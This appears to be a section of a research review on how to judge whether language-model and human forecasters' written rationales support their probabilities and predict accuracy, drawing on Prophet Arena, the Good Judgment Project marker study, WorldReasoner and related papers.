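Prophet Arena shows its judge the reported probability when the judge assesses whether the reasoning supports it. A judge given a forecast of 70% may rate it as reasonable, even if it would have estimated 85% from the same text without the number.

In a stricter test, an evaluator removes the reported probability, *p*, from the rationale, along with any sentence that restates it, and gives the rest to several readers with the question and its resolution criteria. Each reader writes down the probability that the text supports. The average of their answers estimates *r*, and |*p* − *r*| measures the misalignment in units of probability. The signed difference, *p* − *r*, is also worth reporting because it shows whether a model regularly gives higher or lower numbers than its arguments support.

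Readers need enough context to interpret the text. In the Club World Cup example, GPT-4o wrote that it had adjusted the probabilities "slightly". A reader needs the market price to know what GPT-4o adjusted and to guess a number close to its forecast. Evaluators should therefore keep base rates and market prices in the material and remove only the forecaster's conclusion.

The test also needs several readers, because random reading errors inflate the measured gap. With the error of 0.1 assumed earlier, a forecaster whose numbers followed perfectly from its reasoning would still show an average gap of about 0.08 with one reader and 0.04 with five.

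An average can hide disagreement among the readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses a similar problem, how confident a model's answer sounds to readers, by estimating the full distribution of their interpretations. It uses a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/(α + β). A larger α + β indicates closer agreement. With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.12. With α = 80 and β = 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.04. A reported probability of 0.7 is within the normal range of interpretations in the first case but well outside it in the second.

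Language models can take the place of human readers. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) includes a short prompt for having a model estimate the probability of an outcome from a description of a context. Using the rationale as that description would produce an estimate of *r*.

However, the reader model may base its estimate of *r* on its own beliefs about the question. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression of probability a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. People did this too, but much less. An evaluator can check for this by asking the reader model for a forecast without showing it the rationale. If its estimates of *r* stay close to that forecast even when the rationales support different numbers, the model is relying on its own beliefs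 instead of the rationales.

The length of a rationale can also distort the estimates. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. A long rationale could therefore seem to support a more extreme probability than a short one with the same evidence. Having readers judge a summary of fixed length would reduce this effect.

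### Turning words into probabilities

Once the number is gone, readers often have to rely on words such as "likely". Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of human readers. All the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

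The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people placed the word near zero and others near 50. The models also gave higher numbers than people for the other expressions between the fixed points, including "unlikely" and "improbable". A model that reads a cautious rationale may therefore infer a higher probability than a human reader would, and an evaluator could mistake this difference for misalignment between the rationale and the forecast.

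Asking the models to explain their numbers made each one more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. Asking a single model repeatedly can therefore give a false impression of precision, and a panel of different models is better. Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. An evaluator could use this exercise to exclude unreliable readers before the main test.

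Another solution is to fix the meanings in advance. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines ten expressions, each covering a tenth of the scale, so that "unlikely" means 30–40% and "likely" means 60–70%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead takes its values from a 2022 review of how people interpret 35 common expressions. With ten equal ranges, using the midpoint as *r* causes an error of at most five percentage points. But the forecaster and the reader have to use the same definitions, and people who read a rationale written for the public usually won't have seen them.

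### Finding the chance level

An alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated explanation would get. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, measured this for a model that answers questions about time series and forecasts how they will continue, for example solar output or road traffic. GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 5 how well the model's reasoning supported its output. Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the samples to pair each output with the reasoning from a different one, and had GPT-5.4 score the new pairs.

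| Task | Own reasoning | Reasoning from another sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a series | 4.72 | 1.45 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting a series | 3.26 | 2.53 | 0.73 |

The forecasts scored 3.26 with their own reasoning and 2.53 with reasoning about a different series, so most of the score had nothing to do with the particular forecast. Prophet Arena has no such control, so it is unknown how much of GPT-5's 3.97 for alignment a mismatched explanation would have earned. Zhang and colleagues did not check GPT-5.4's scores against human raters, which weakens the comparison between 3.26 and 2.53.

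Their question-answering results also allow a comparison within a single model, which Prophet Arena's averages do not. Among 844 answers, reasoning scored 4.90 for support when the answer was correct and 4.43 when it was wrong. Correct answers had better support in all 12 subject areas, but the reasoning usually seemed to justify wrong answers too. These answers were not forecasts, so the gap may differ for probabilities of future events.

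For yes/no questions, an evaluator could swap the reported probabilities between questions and leave the rationales in place. The questions should be similar, because a judge can reject a football rationale attached to an inflation forecast without considering the number. The same control works for the hidden-number test. If a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, two picked at random differ by 6.7 percentage points on average, so a typical gap of 6 points between *p* and *r* would be hardly better than chance. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average random gap would be 33 points, and a gap of 6 would show close alignment.

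### Calculating the number from stated weights

A forecaster can avoid having *r* inferred by calculating its probability from numbers stated in the rationale. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built an agent that does this. It converts a base probability into odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. It then multiplies the odds by a stated factor for each piece of evidence and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose the base probability of a stock-market filing is 20%, which gives odds of 0.25. If news of preparations doubles the odds and a falling market multiplies them by 0.8, the final odds are 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

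Cao and colleagues compared this method with one in which the agent considered the same kinds of evidence but chose the final probability by judgement. On 37 events from the prediction market Polymarket, the calculated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0764 and the judged probabilities 0.0815. This comparison tests alignment more directly than comparing different models, because it changes only the last step. But 37 events are too few to be conclusive. By the δ/√*N* rule, a gap of 0.005 would be convincing only if the two methods' probabilities typically differed by less than about 0.015.

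The agent's factors also contained errors, which the calculation carried into the reported probability. After a set of questions about share prices had resolved, an LLM judge compared the factors with what had happened. It rated 73% of them correct in direction and 66% about right in size, and it judged far more to be too strong than too weak. Some sensible factors may have been rated wrong only because prices happened to move the other way.

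## What human forecasters' written reasons reveal about their accuracy

Prophet Arena compares only 11 models. Human forecasting tournaments have collected written rationales from thousands of people on questions whose answers are now known, so they allow a much better test of whether better-reasoned forecasts are more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues ran the largest such test, using 55,463 forecasts from a tournament held from 2011 to 2015.

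### Earlier studies of forecasters' language

The first studies relied on word counts and dictionaries. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) describes 2017 work by Andrew Schwartz and colleagues, who studied the language of good justifications and measured quality by ratings, benefit and influence.

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The accurate group wrote longer justifications (69 words and punctuation marks on average, against 47), made more tentative statements, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. A program using only the text distinguished the top 200 forecasters from the bottom 200 with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65% with 1,000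 people in each group, which included nearly everyone.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, found that the best forecasters more often used comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that give a base rate. On a question about a North Korean missile launch, for example, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that range was in 2017. Another did not, writing instead that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. The best forecasters also wrote more about considerations that pointed in opposite directions.

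### Sixty markers and two measures of accuracy

The 2026 study uses a language model to look for many more such habits. Its data come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words. The minimum matters because many forecasters picked stock phrases from a menu. One of these, "Affirming prior forecast", appears more than 37,000 times in the full data.

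GPT-4o scored every rationale on 60 patterns, giving 0 for no evidence of a pattern, 1 for some or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" covers the use of base rates and simple models, and "Simplification Bias" covers reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. "Forecast and Rationale Align" requires that the outcome described as most likely gets the highest probability and that the uncertainty in the text matches the size of that probability. The team recorded in advance whether it expected each pattern to accompany better or worse forecasts.

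Karvetski and colleagues then combined the scores into one composite using LASSO, a regression method that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions, used them to score forecasts on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had covered every question. This way, no forecast's composite depended on the outcome of its own question.

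Their first measure of accuracy compares a single forecast with the crowd. If *c* is the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by other people, then

relative accuracy = (*c* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)²

and a positive value means the forecaster did better than the crowd. With the crowd at 20%, a forecast of 10% earns 0.03 if the event does not happen and loses 0.17 if it does. The average was −0.04, and 43% of forecasts beat the crowd.

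The second measure covers a whole season. For each question, it averages the forecaster's daily Brier scores while the question was open and expresses the result in standard deviations above or below the other forecasters on that question. The season score is the average of these results across all the forecaster's questions. Karvetski and colleagues used it for the 1,770 cases in which a forecaster wrote rationales for at least ten questions in a season. Unlike the first measure, it rewards people who update their forecasts as news comes in.

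### How well the markers predict accuracy

The table gives the correlations with both measures, including those from two later comparisons with human readers.

| Sample | Composite, single forecasts | Alternative, single forecasts | Composite, forecasters | Alternative, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 tournament, against older text analysis | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Rated rationales from its last season, against human ratings | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
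| A newer experiment, against human ratings | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 is real but small. If both quantities were normally distributed, then in a random pair of forecasts, the one with the higher composite would be more accurate about 56% of the time. For a random pair of forecasters, where the correlation is 0.51, this would rise to about 67%. Much of the difference is due to averaging, which reduces the noise from individual outcomes, but the season measure also gives credit for updating, which a first rationale does not contain.

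For single forecasts, 21 of the 23 individual patterns that correlated clearly significantly with accuracy did so in the predicted direction. For forecasters, 34 of 36 did. "Forecast and Rationale Align" has the largest positive weight at both levels. "Extreme Confidence" has the largest negative weight for single forecasts. For forecasters, "Simplification Bias" has the largest negative weight, followed by "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" and "Inside View" (ignoring past cases).

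Some weights are harder to interpret as signs of good reasoning. Agreeing with a teammate has the third-largest positive weight for forecasters, perhaps because it identifies people on good teams. Words such as "could" and "might" have negative weights for forecasts, although Zong and colleagues found that better forecasters write more tentatively.

The prominence of alignment fits the idea that when people depart from their own arguments, they seldom correct the errors in them. But GPT-4o found alignment in nearly every rationale, so the marker mainly identifies the minority that fit their forecasts poorly. The marker is also sensitive to the prompt. When GPT-4o scored misalignment without the other 59 patterns, it found clear misalignment in 497 of 500 rationales, an absurd result that did not occur when it scored all the patterns together. The composite is more robust, with correlations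 of 0.15 and 0.54 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring.

Karvetski and colleagues judged whether these correlations are useful by comparing the composite with other signs of skill. They fitted the composite's weights on one season and tested them on the next. The season measure here also gives credit for answering more questions.

| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with season accuracy |
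|---|---|---|
| Composite of the markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is the best guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy. For a single forecast, the written rationale is at least as informative, and it is available even when the forecaster has no record. Scoring a rationale cost less than a cent.

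### Screening out weak forecasts

The composite score is much better at identifying bad forecasts than at ranking good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average relative accuracy rose by 0.09 across the bottom three groups (from −0.13 to −0.04), 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, the gain was 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

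Part of this asymmetry comes from the measure, which gives bad forecasts far more room to differ from one another than good ones. The expected relative accuracy is (*c* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)², so nobody can expect to beat a crowd that is exactly right. If the crowd and the best available probability are both 10%, a forecast of 5% has an expected loss of 0.0025, and a forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.16.

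The newer experiment ranked forecasts within each question, giving good and bad ones equal room on the scale, so its results can separate this effect from a weakness of the markers. The composite still distinguished forecasts mainly at the bottom, where the average rank rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 in the middle and 0.01 at the top. The markers themselves are therefore little help in choosing between two competent rationales.

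That limits how much screening can improve accuracy. Discarding the lowest ninth of the tournament forecasts would improve the average score of the rest by about 0.01. Karvetski and colleagues also took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 with the best composites and combined them. This barely improved the accuracy of the median forecast, because a few extreme forecasts have little effect on a median anyway. If 27 people say 10% and three say 90%, removing the three lowers the mean from 18% to 10% but leaves the median at 10%. Choosing people by their average composite over the season worked better, as did choosing them by past accuracy.

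### What human readers reward

In the last season of the tournament, other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions rated some rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. Their rubric was the project's checklist of good practice, which includes comparison classes and attention to other people's views. On the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the correlation between average rating and accuracy was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the composite.

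Disagreement between readers is not the main reason their ratings had little to do with accuracy. Two readers' ratings of the same rationale correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings, and the average of 11 such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.84. As a group, the readers were measuring something fairly consistently.

Length explains much of why readers' ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which in this sample was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.03). But holding length constant raises the correlation between ratings and accuracy only to about 0.11, less than half the composite's. Readers generally liked the right things, such as concrete facts, and disliked vague generalities and gut feeling, but they gave them the wrong weights. For example, "Extreme Confidence"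 was the strongest negative predictor of accuracy in a regression on all the markers, but it made almost no difference to readers' ratings.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), model-written explanations also appeared to increase people's reliance on AI predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. With persuasive explanations, fewer people outperformed the AI.

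The problem remains when a model replaces the human reader. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, the models' more than the humans'. An LLM judge that gives one overall mark for quality may therefore be even more easily swayed than a person. Asking the judge about 60 specific patterns and fitting their weights to past outcomes offers some protection, since patterns that sway the judge but don't predict accuracy get no weight.

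Human readers did better in the newer experiment, *Team Dynamics*, which supplied 42,809 rationales with readers' ratings of how helpful each was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the composite's 0.16, although length was the best single predictor of a high rating, ahead of factual content. The change of rubric may have helped, because readers can find a rationale useful without checking it for particular techniques. But the experiment had only 24 questions, so all the scores depended on the same few outcomes, and the 0.03 gap could easily reverse on another set of questions. The composite still correlated more strongly with the accuracy of forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings.

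### The number in front of the scorer

GPT-4o saw the reported probability next to each rationale. The readers who rated the tournament rationales did not, and the older text analysis counted features of the words. Both comparisons therefore give the composite an advantage, and part of its success may come from the probability rather than the reasoning.

The forecast probability alone can predict a good deal about accuracy. Suppose the crowd is usually right to say about 10% on a set of questions. Forecasts near 50% would then do 0.16 worse than the crowd on average, so a scorer that ignored the rationales and marked down those forecasts would predict relative accuracy well. GPT-4o could do something similar through markers that are meant to describe the text. It can record misalignment when a 50% forecast accompanies a rationale that calls the event unlikely, and extreme confidence when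 the forecast is 99%.

The weights give some reason for suspicion. "Extreme Confidence" means saying that the event will or will not happen, or that the outcome is nearly certain. "Inevitable or Impossible" means calling it inevitable or impossible. The two categories are almost the same, yet for single forecasts "Extreme Confidence" has the largest negative weight and "Inevitable or Impossible" has the second-largest positive one. Overlapping predictors can get opposite weights for purely statistical reasons, but the pair may also separate extreme numbers that tend to be right from those that tend to be wrong.

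A better control would add the reported probability, and its distances from 50% and from the crowd median, to the regression and measure how much the markers still contribute. Hiding the probability would not be a fair control, because nobody can judge alignment without it. Karvetski and colleagues varied the scoring model, the prompt, the size of the crowd and the type of regression, but they do not report a control for the probability in the main text or the appendices.

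*Team Dynamics* provides a partial check. Its forecasters predicted quantities rather than yes/no events, giving the values they thought the answer had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They didn't choose probabilities, so GPT-4o couldn't be influenced by ones near 0%, 50% or 100%. The composite still reached 0.16 with its weights unchanged from the tournament, which is good evidence that the signal doesn't come only from extreme probabilities. It may not come only from the text either, since a wildly implausible value or a very narrow range could still have influenced GPT-4o.

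The same experiment addresses a second concern, that GPT-4o may have marked down incorrect forecasts on questions from 2011 to 2015 because its training data, which run to October 2023, included the outcomes. The *Team Dynamics* questions resolved in the summer of 2025, so their outcomes could not have been in that data.

### Training that changed the rationales

A correlation doesn't show whether people would forecast better if they adopted the habits that the markers reward. The tournament included a randomised experiment that bears on this, in which some forecasters were trained in probability, including how to use comparison classes and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones.

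Training raised the scores for five patterns, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based", even after adjustment for trained people's longer rationales. Season accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, since the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.2 to 0.2. If training had raised the composite by 0.3 standard deviations, and the 0.51 correlation were entirely causal, accuracy would have improved by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Still, the result shows that people can learn to write rationales that score better without a measurable gain in accuracy.

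### Rationales written by models

No published study appears to have applied the 60 markers to model-written forecasts and compared the scores with outcomes. There are several reasons to expect weaker results than for people.

Models write fluently and rarely admit to guessing, so their rationales probably vary less than people's. Less variation means a lower correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. If models' composite scores had half the spread of people's, the single-forecast correlation of 0.19 would shrink to about 0.10, and the correlation of 0.51 to about 0.28. An evaluator would then need nearly 800 independent forecasts, instead of about 215, to detect the single-forecast correlation with 80% power. The missing variation would also be mostly among low scores, where the markers predict accuracy best. Prophet Arena shows some of this uniformity. Yang and colleagues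 report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same average score there for extracting evidence, although their Brier scores differed. The best systems are now about level with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, so the most interesting comparisons are between strong forecasters, whom the markers hardly separate.

Prompts can also produce the markers directly. For example, the Metaculus prompt makes every bot write down how much time is left. "Timing" has the second-largest positive weight for human forecasters, presumably because people who think of the deadline unprompted tend to be careful. Mentioning the deadline isn't evidence that a bot is careful if the prompt told it to do so.

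Even where models do vary in a feature of their reasoning, that feature may not relate to accuracy as it does in people. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares 28 elements of reasoning in correct and incorrect solutions by people and by models, on tasks other than forecasting. Twelve elements were more present in correct solutions from both. People and models were less alike in the share of the reasoning that each element took up, where the differences between correct and incorrect solutions correlated at only 0.29 between the two groups. For example, logical coherence took up a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones in people, but a smaller share in models.

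Expressions of confidence may also carry over poorly from human forecasters to language models. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered factual questions, and 75% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but ranking answers by how much they hedged would place a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one only 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. A marker like "Extreme Confidence" would miss most such errors.

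Alignment between the reasoning and the forecast is the marker most likely to also predict accuracy in language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support, so alignment should vary detectably between forecasts. Weights fitted to human forecasters in 2011–2015 reflect those people's mistakes, so an evaluator would have to fit new weights to models' own forecasts, controlling for the reported probability.

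## Finding the right causes without finding the right probability

Prophet Arena's rubric and the 60 markers both judge a rationale by its text. Another way is to wait for the outcome, work out which events caused it and check whether the forecaster had identified them. *WorldReasoner*, which a team at the University of Cambridge published in June 2026, does this for 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 from news stories. It scores outcome, evidence and reasoning separately, so it can show whether models that identify the right causes also give the right probability.

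### Three separate scores

Each question has a simulated forecast date, normally halfway between its opening and its resolution. The model can search a fixed collection of articles, and a filter hides everything from the forecast date onwards. The model submits an answer, a probability, its sources and, in some settings, a causal graph. The graph is a set of dated events with arrows showing which led to others.

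The outcome score covers accuracy and the Brier score. The evidence score is source precision, the share of the articles a model uses that also appear in a reference set collected after the question resolved. If a model uses ten articles and six are in the set, its source precision is 60%.

The reasoning score is key-event recall, the share of the five most important reference events that appear in the model's graph. Two events match if their descriptions are similar enough and their dates are at most seven days apart. Matching relies on shared words, so it misses some paraphrases. Matching by meaning instead raises average recall from 9.8% to 14.2% when models search and build a graph.

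### Building the reference graph

After a question resolves, one language-model agent collects articles and writes an explanation of how the outcome came about. A second agent turns the explanation into a graph, which must have more than ten events, at least 20 sources and a causal chain of at least three steps. If it doesn't, the agent adds events and tries again.

The second agent also records how events affected the outcome. It gives each effect a direction, plus a magnitude and a confidence, both from 0 to 1. An event's impact score is its magnitude times its confidence, and the five events with the highest scores become the key events. An event with a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72, so it ranks above one with a magnitude of 1 and a confidence of 0.6.

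Human annotators checked 492 reference events and accepted 336 (68%). They rejected 113 (23%) for factual errors and left 43 undecided. Of the rejected events, 60 lacked support in the source, 27 had the wrong date, and 26 could not be verified as having happened as described. If key events have the same error rate, more than one in five of them is wrong, so even a perfect forecaster could not reach 100% recall.

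The annotators did not check the impact scores that determine the top five. The Cambridge team instead compared the graphs with Polymarket prices. On 81 questions, the net direction of the events matched the net price movement 75% of the time. But much of this agreement is automatic, because the agent knew the outcome and market prices usually end up close to it. In a stricter check of price movements around individual events, the two agreed in 60% of 278 cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

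### What search and causal graphs add

The main test used six models and 120 questions. For each model, it excluded questions that opened before that model's training cutoff, which left 525 model-question pairs. This filter matters a lot for recent models. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all the questions right but only 52.7% of those that passed the filter.

| Setting | Accuracy | Brier score | Source precision | Key-event recall |
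|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | 0.243 | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | 0.252 | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 0.205 | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 0.223 | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 0.188 | 68.4% | 14.4% |

The Brier scores in the table are averages of the six models' published scores, weighted by each model's number of pairs. They cover only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Without tools, the models scored barely better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. Search improved both accuracy and the Brier score. Asking for a causal graph in addition to search made the Brier score worse for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.039.

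A model's accuracy can change while its Brier score barely moves. GPT-5.4 got five fewer of its 55 questions right with the graph than without it, but its Brier score was almost unchanged (0.182 against 0.181). Some of the five may have been forecasts that fell just below 50%, and others may have been numerical questions, which count only towards accuracy.

GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. Search raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 59.3% but made its probabilities worse. Its Brier score worsened from 0.258 to 0.273, and its logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily, fell from −0.73 to −1.15. A constant forecast of 50% would score −0.69 on the logarithmic measure.

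*WorldReasoner* also compares the reasoning behind correct and incorrect forecasts.

| Setting | Recall, correct | Recall, incorrect | Source precision, correct | Source precision, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, no search | 5.1% | 4.7% | – | – |
| Search | – | – | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and causal graph | 10.8% | 8.0% | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 15.0% | 12.9% | 70.1% | 64.8% |

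With search and a graph, correct forecasts identified an average of 0.54 key events out of five and incorrect ones 0.40, a difference of about one event for every seven forecasts. This gap is small but appears in all six models. The gap in source precision is larger but less consistent across models, at 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro and −4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Differences between questions may account for part of both gaps, since events with thorough news coverage may be easier to explain and to forecast. Comparing correct and incorrect forecasts of the same question would remove that influence.

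### The step from evidence to probability

The Cambridge team suggests that the next bottleneck is the "decision layer", the step that turns evidence into a probability. Its main example is GPT-4o, which had the lowest accuracy with search and a graph (55.1%) but recalled 12.6% of key events, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 13.3%. However, the accuracy and recall figures come from different settings. The recall figures are from the day before resolution. At the normal forecast date, GPT-4o recalled only 7.2% of key events, against 12.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

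The example works better if both figures come from the day before resolution. On that day, GPT-4o was right 66.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 79.6%, with nearly equal recall of the key events. But both models missed more than 85% of those events, so it is hard to be sure that they had the evidence they needed and merely misjudged it.

A better test keeps the evidence fixed and changes only how the model turns it into a probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEAP*. They had a model assess each piece of evidence separately, then used a formula to combine the assessments with a base rate. On a diagnostic set of questions, this method had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.269 when the model read all the evidence at once and gave a forecast. Its expected calibration error was also lower, at 0.088 compared with 0.184.

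Part of the improvement came from the base rate. When Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary method the same base rate and averaged two of its answers, its Brier score improved to 0.250. In their main comparison of five models, the new method improved the Brier score for three and slightly worsened it for two. Models can therefore lose accuracy in the last step even with the same evidence, but how much they lose varies by model.

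Sometimes a forecaster finds relevant evidence but leaves it out of the forecast. Cao and colleagues found this in share-price forecasts for April 22, 2026, when news of a ceasefire involving Iran was driving a broad market rally. Their agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of its forecasts included it as a factor.

Finding evidence also still limits forecast accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions. Search improved every model's Brier score, and models that read more pages tended to improve more (a rank correlation of 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved less than five of the other seven models did. With search, its overall score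 was close to GPT-6 Astra's, but its expected calibration error was nearly twice as high (0.110 against 0.058).

### Hindsight in the reference graph

The agent that chooses the key events already knows the outcome, which can cause hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Suppose a forecaster gives a new drug an 80% chance of approval by June 30, citing strong trial results and a favourable vote by expert advisers. In early June, inspectors find contamination at the factory, and the regulator postpones its decision. The key events will probably include the inspection and the postponement, which no article could have reported at the time of the forecast, so the forecaster's recall may be zero.

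If the regulator had approved the drug, the same rationale would have matched the trial results and the vote. Even if 80% was exactly the right probability, one in five such forecasts will be compared with a graph of the events that made it fail. Correct forecasts would then have higher recall than incorrect ones even though the reasoning was equally good. This could explain some of the gap between 10.8% and 8.0%.

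People have the same difficulty when they judge decisions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of a physician's decision averaged 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. The outcome affected ratings even among participants who said it should not count.

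*WorldReasoner*'s design partly addresses the objection. Its recall score gives credit for identifying an event, whatever probability the model reports. A forecaster who listed a failed inspection in early June as a risk, but still gave the drug an 80% chance, could get credit for identifying the inspection. *WorldReasoner* also scores outcome and evidence separately, so a forecast can do badly on outcome and well on evidence. An LLM judge with a rubric, as in Prophet Arena, doesn't need an outcome, but it can't determine which causes turned out to matter.

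The definition of recall does not exclude key events that happen after the forecast date, which a model can match only by predicting them to within a week. Recall rose from 9.8% to 14.4% when the forecast date moved to the day before resolution, as one would expect if some key events had happened after the earlier forecast date. Cao and colleagues used a fairer rule in their audit of share-price forecasts, counting a factor as missed only if supporting information was available when the agent made its forecast.

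Hindsight is more useful when it draws on many cases, because it can then show which kinds of evidence regularly matter. The graph for a single question may mostly reflect bad luck. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of past mergers written with knowledge of how each deal ended. They tested it on 404 later deals, using a Brier score that gave completed and failed deals equal weight. The model scored 0.151, and leaving out the hindsight made the score worse by 0.032.

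### Recency bias, rumours and definition drift

Plausible reasoning can also lead a model away from a good forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. On average across the models, news raised accuracy from 47% to 59% on finance questions but lowered it from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology.

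Accuracy is the safer measure here because some of the published Brier scores are impossible. On geopolitics questions without news, GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40. If its answers matched its probabilities, the worst possible score at that accuracy would be about 0.34, which would require confidence close to 50% in every right answer and complete certainty in every wrong one. The calculation may have treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

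Karkar and Chopra name three ways news misled the models, with an example of each. The table shows the probability of a yes in the full responses.

| Failure | Question | Without news | With news | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Will the S&P 500 share index be above 6,050 on June 13? | 34% | 54% | No |
| Rumour overweighting | Will tariffs on China be above 150% by the end of June? | 12% | 42% | No |
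| Definition drift | Will MATS applications open in March? | 58% | 35% | Yes |

Recency bias means giving recent news too much weight relative to longer-run patterns. In one forecast, the news supplied to the model included the S&P 500's level, near 6,000, and analysts' raised targets. The model correctly identified the rise needed, 0.8% in two trading days, but gave it a probability of about 50%. If daily changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the probability is only about 28%. The news had improved the model's facts by supplying the index level, which it previously lacked, but the forecast was still too high on the evidence available at the time, whatever the outcome.

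Giving models more of the earlier news may not help. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested versions of the DeepSeek R1 model with either the latest news item or the whole sequence. The whole sequence did not consistently improve results, and it often made the larger models worse at revising their forecasts in the same direction as people.

Rumour overweighting means treating speculation as settled. Karkar and Chopra write that headlines about possible tariff rises made the model switch its answer to yes, but the model's full response in their appendix is still no. Some increase from 12% was reasonable, because the snippets reported that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%. The example is therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning failure than the S&P 500 forecast.

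Definition drift occurs when the news changes how a model interprets a term. Without news, the model assumed that MATS was an academic programme that usually opened applications in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model argued sensibly that registration for a trade show in late March opens months earlier, and its 35% forecast follows from that argument. A judge who scored only alignment would have no reason to mark it down.

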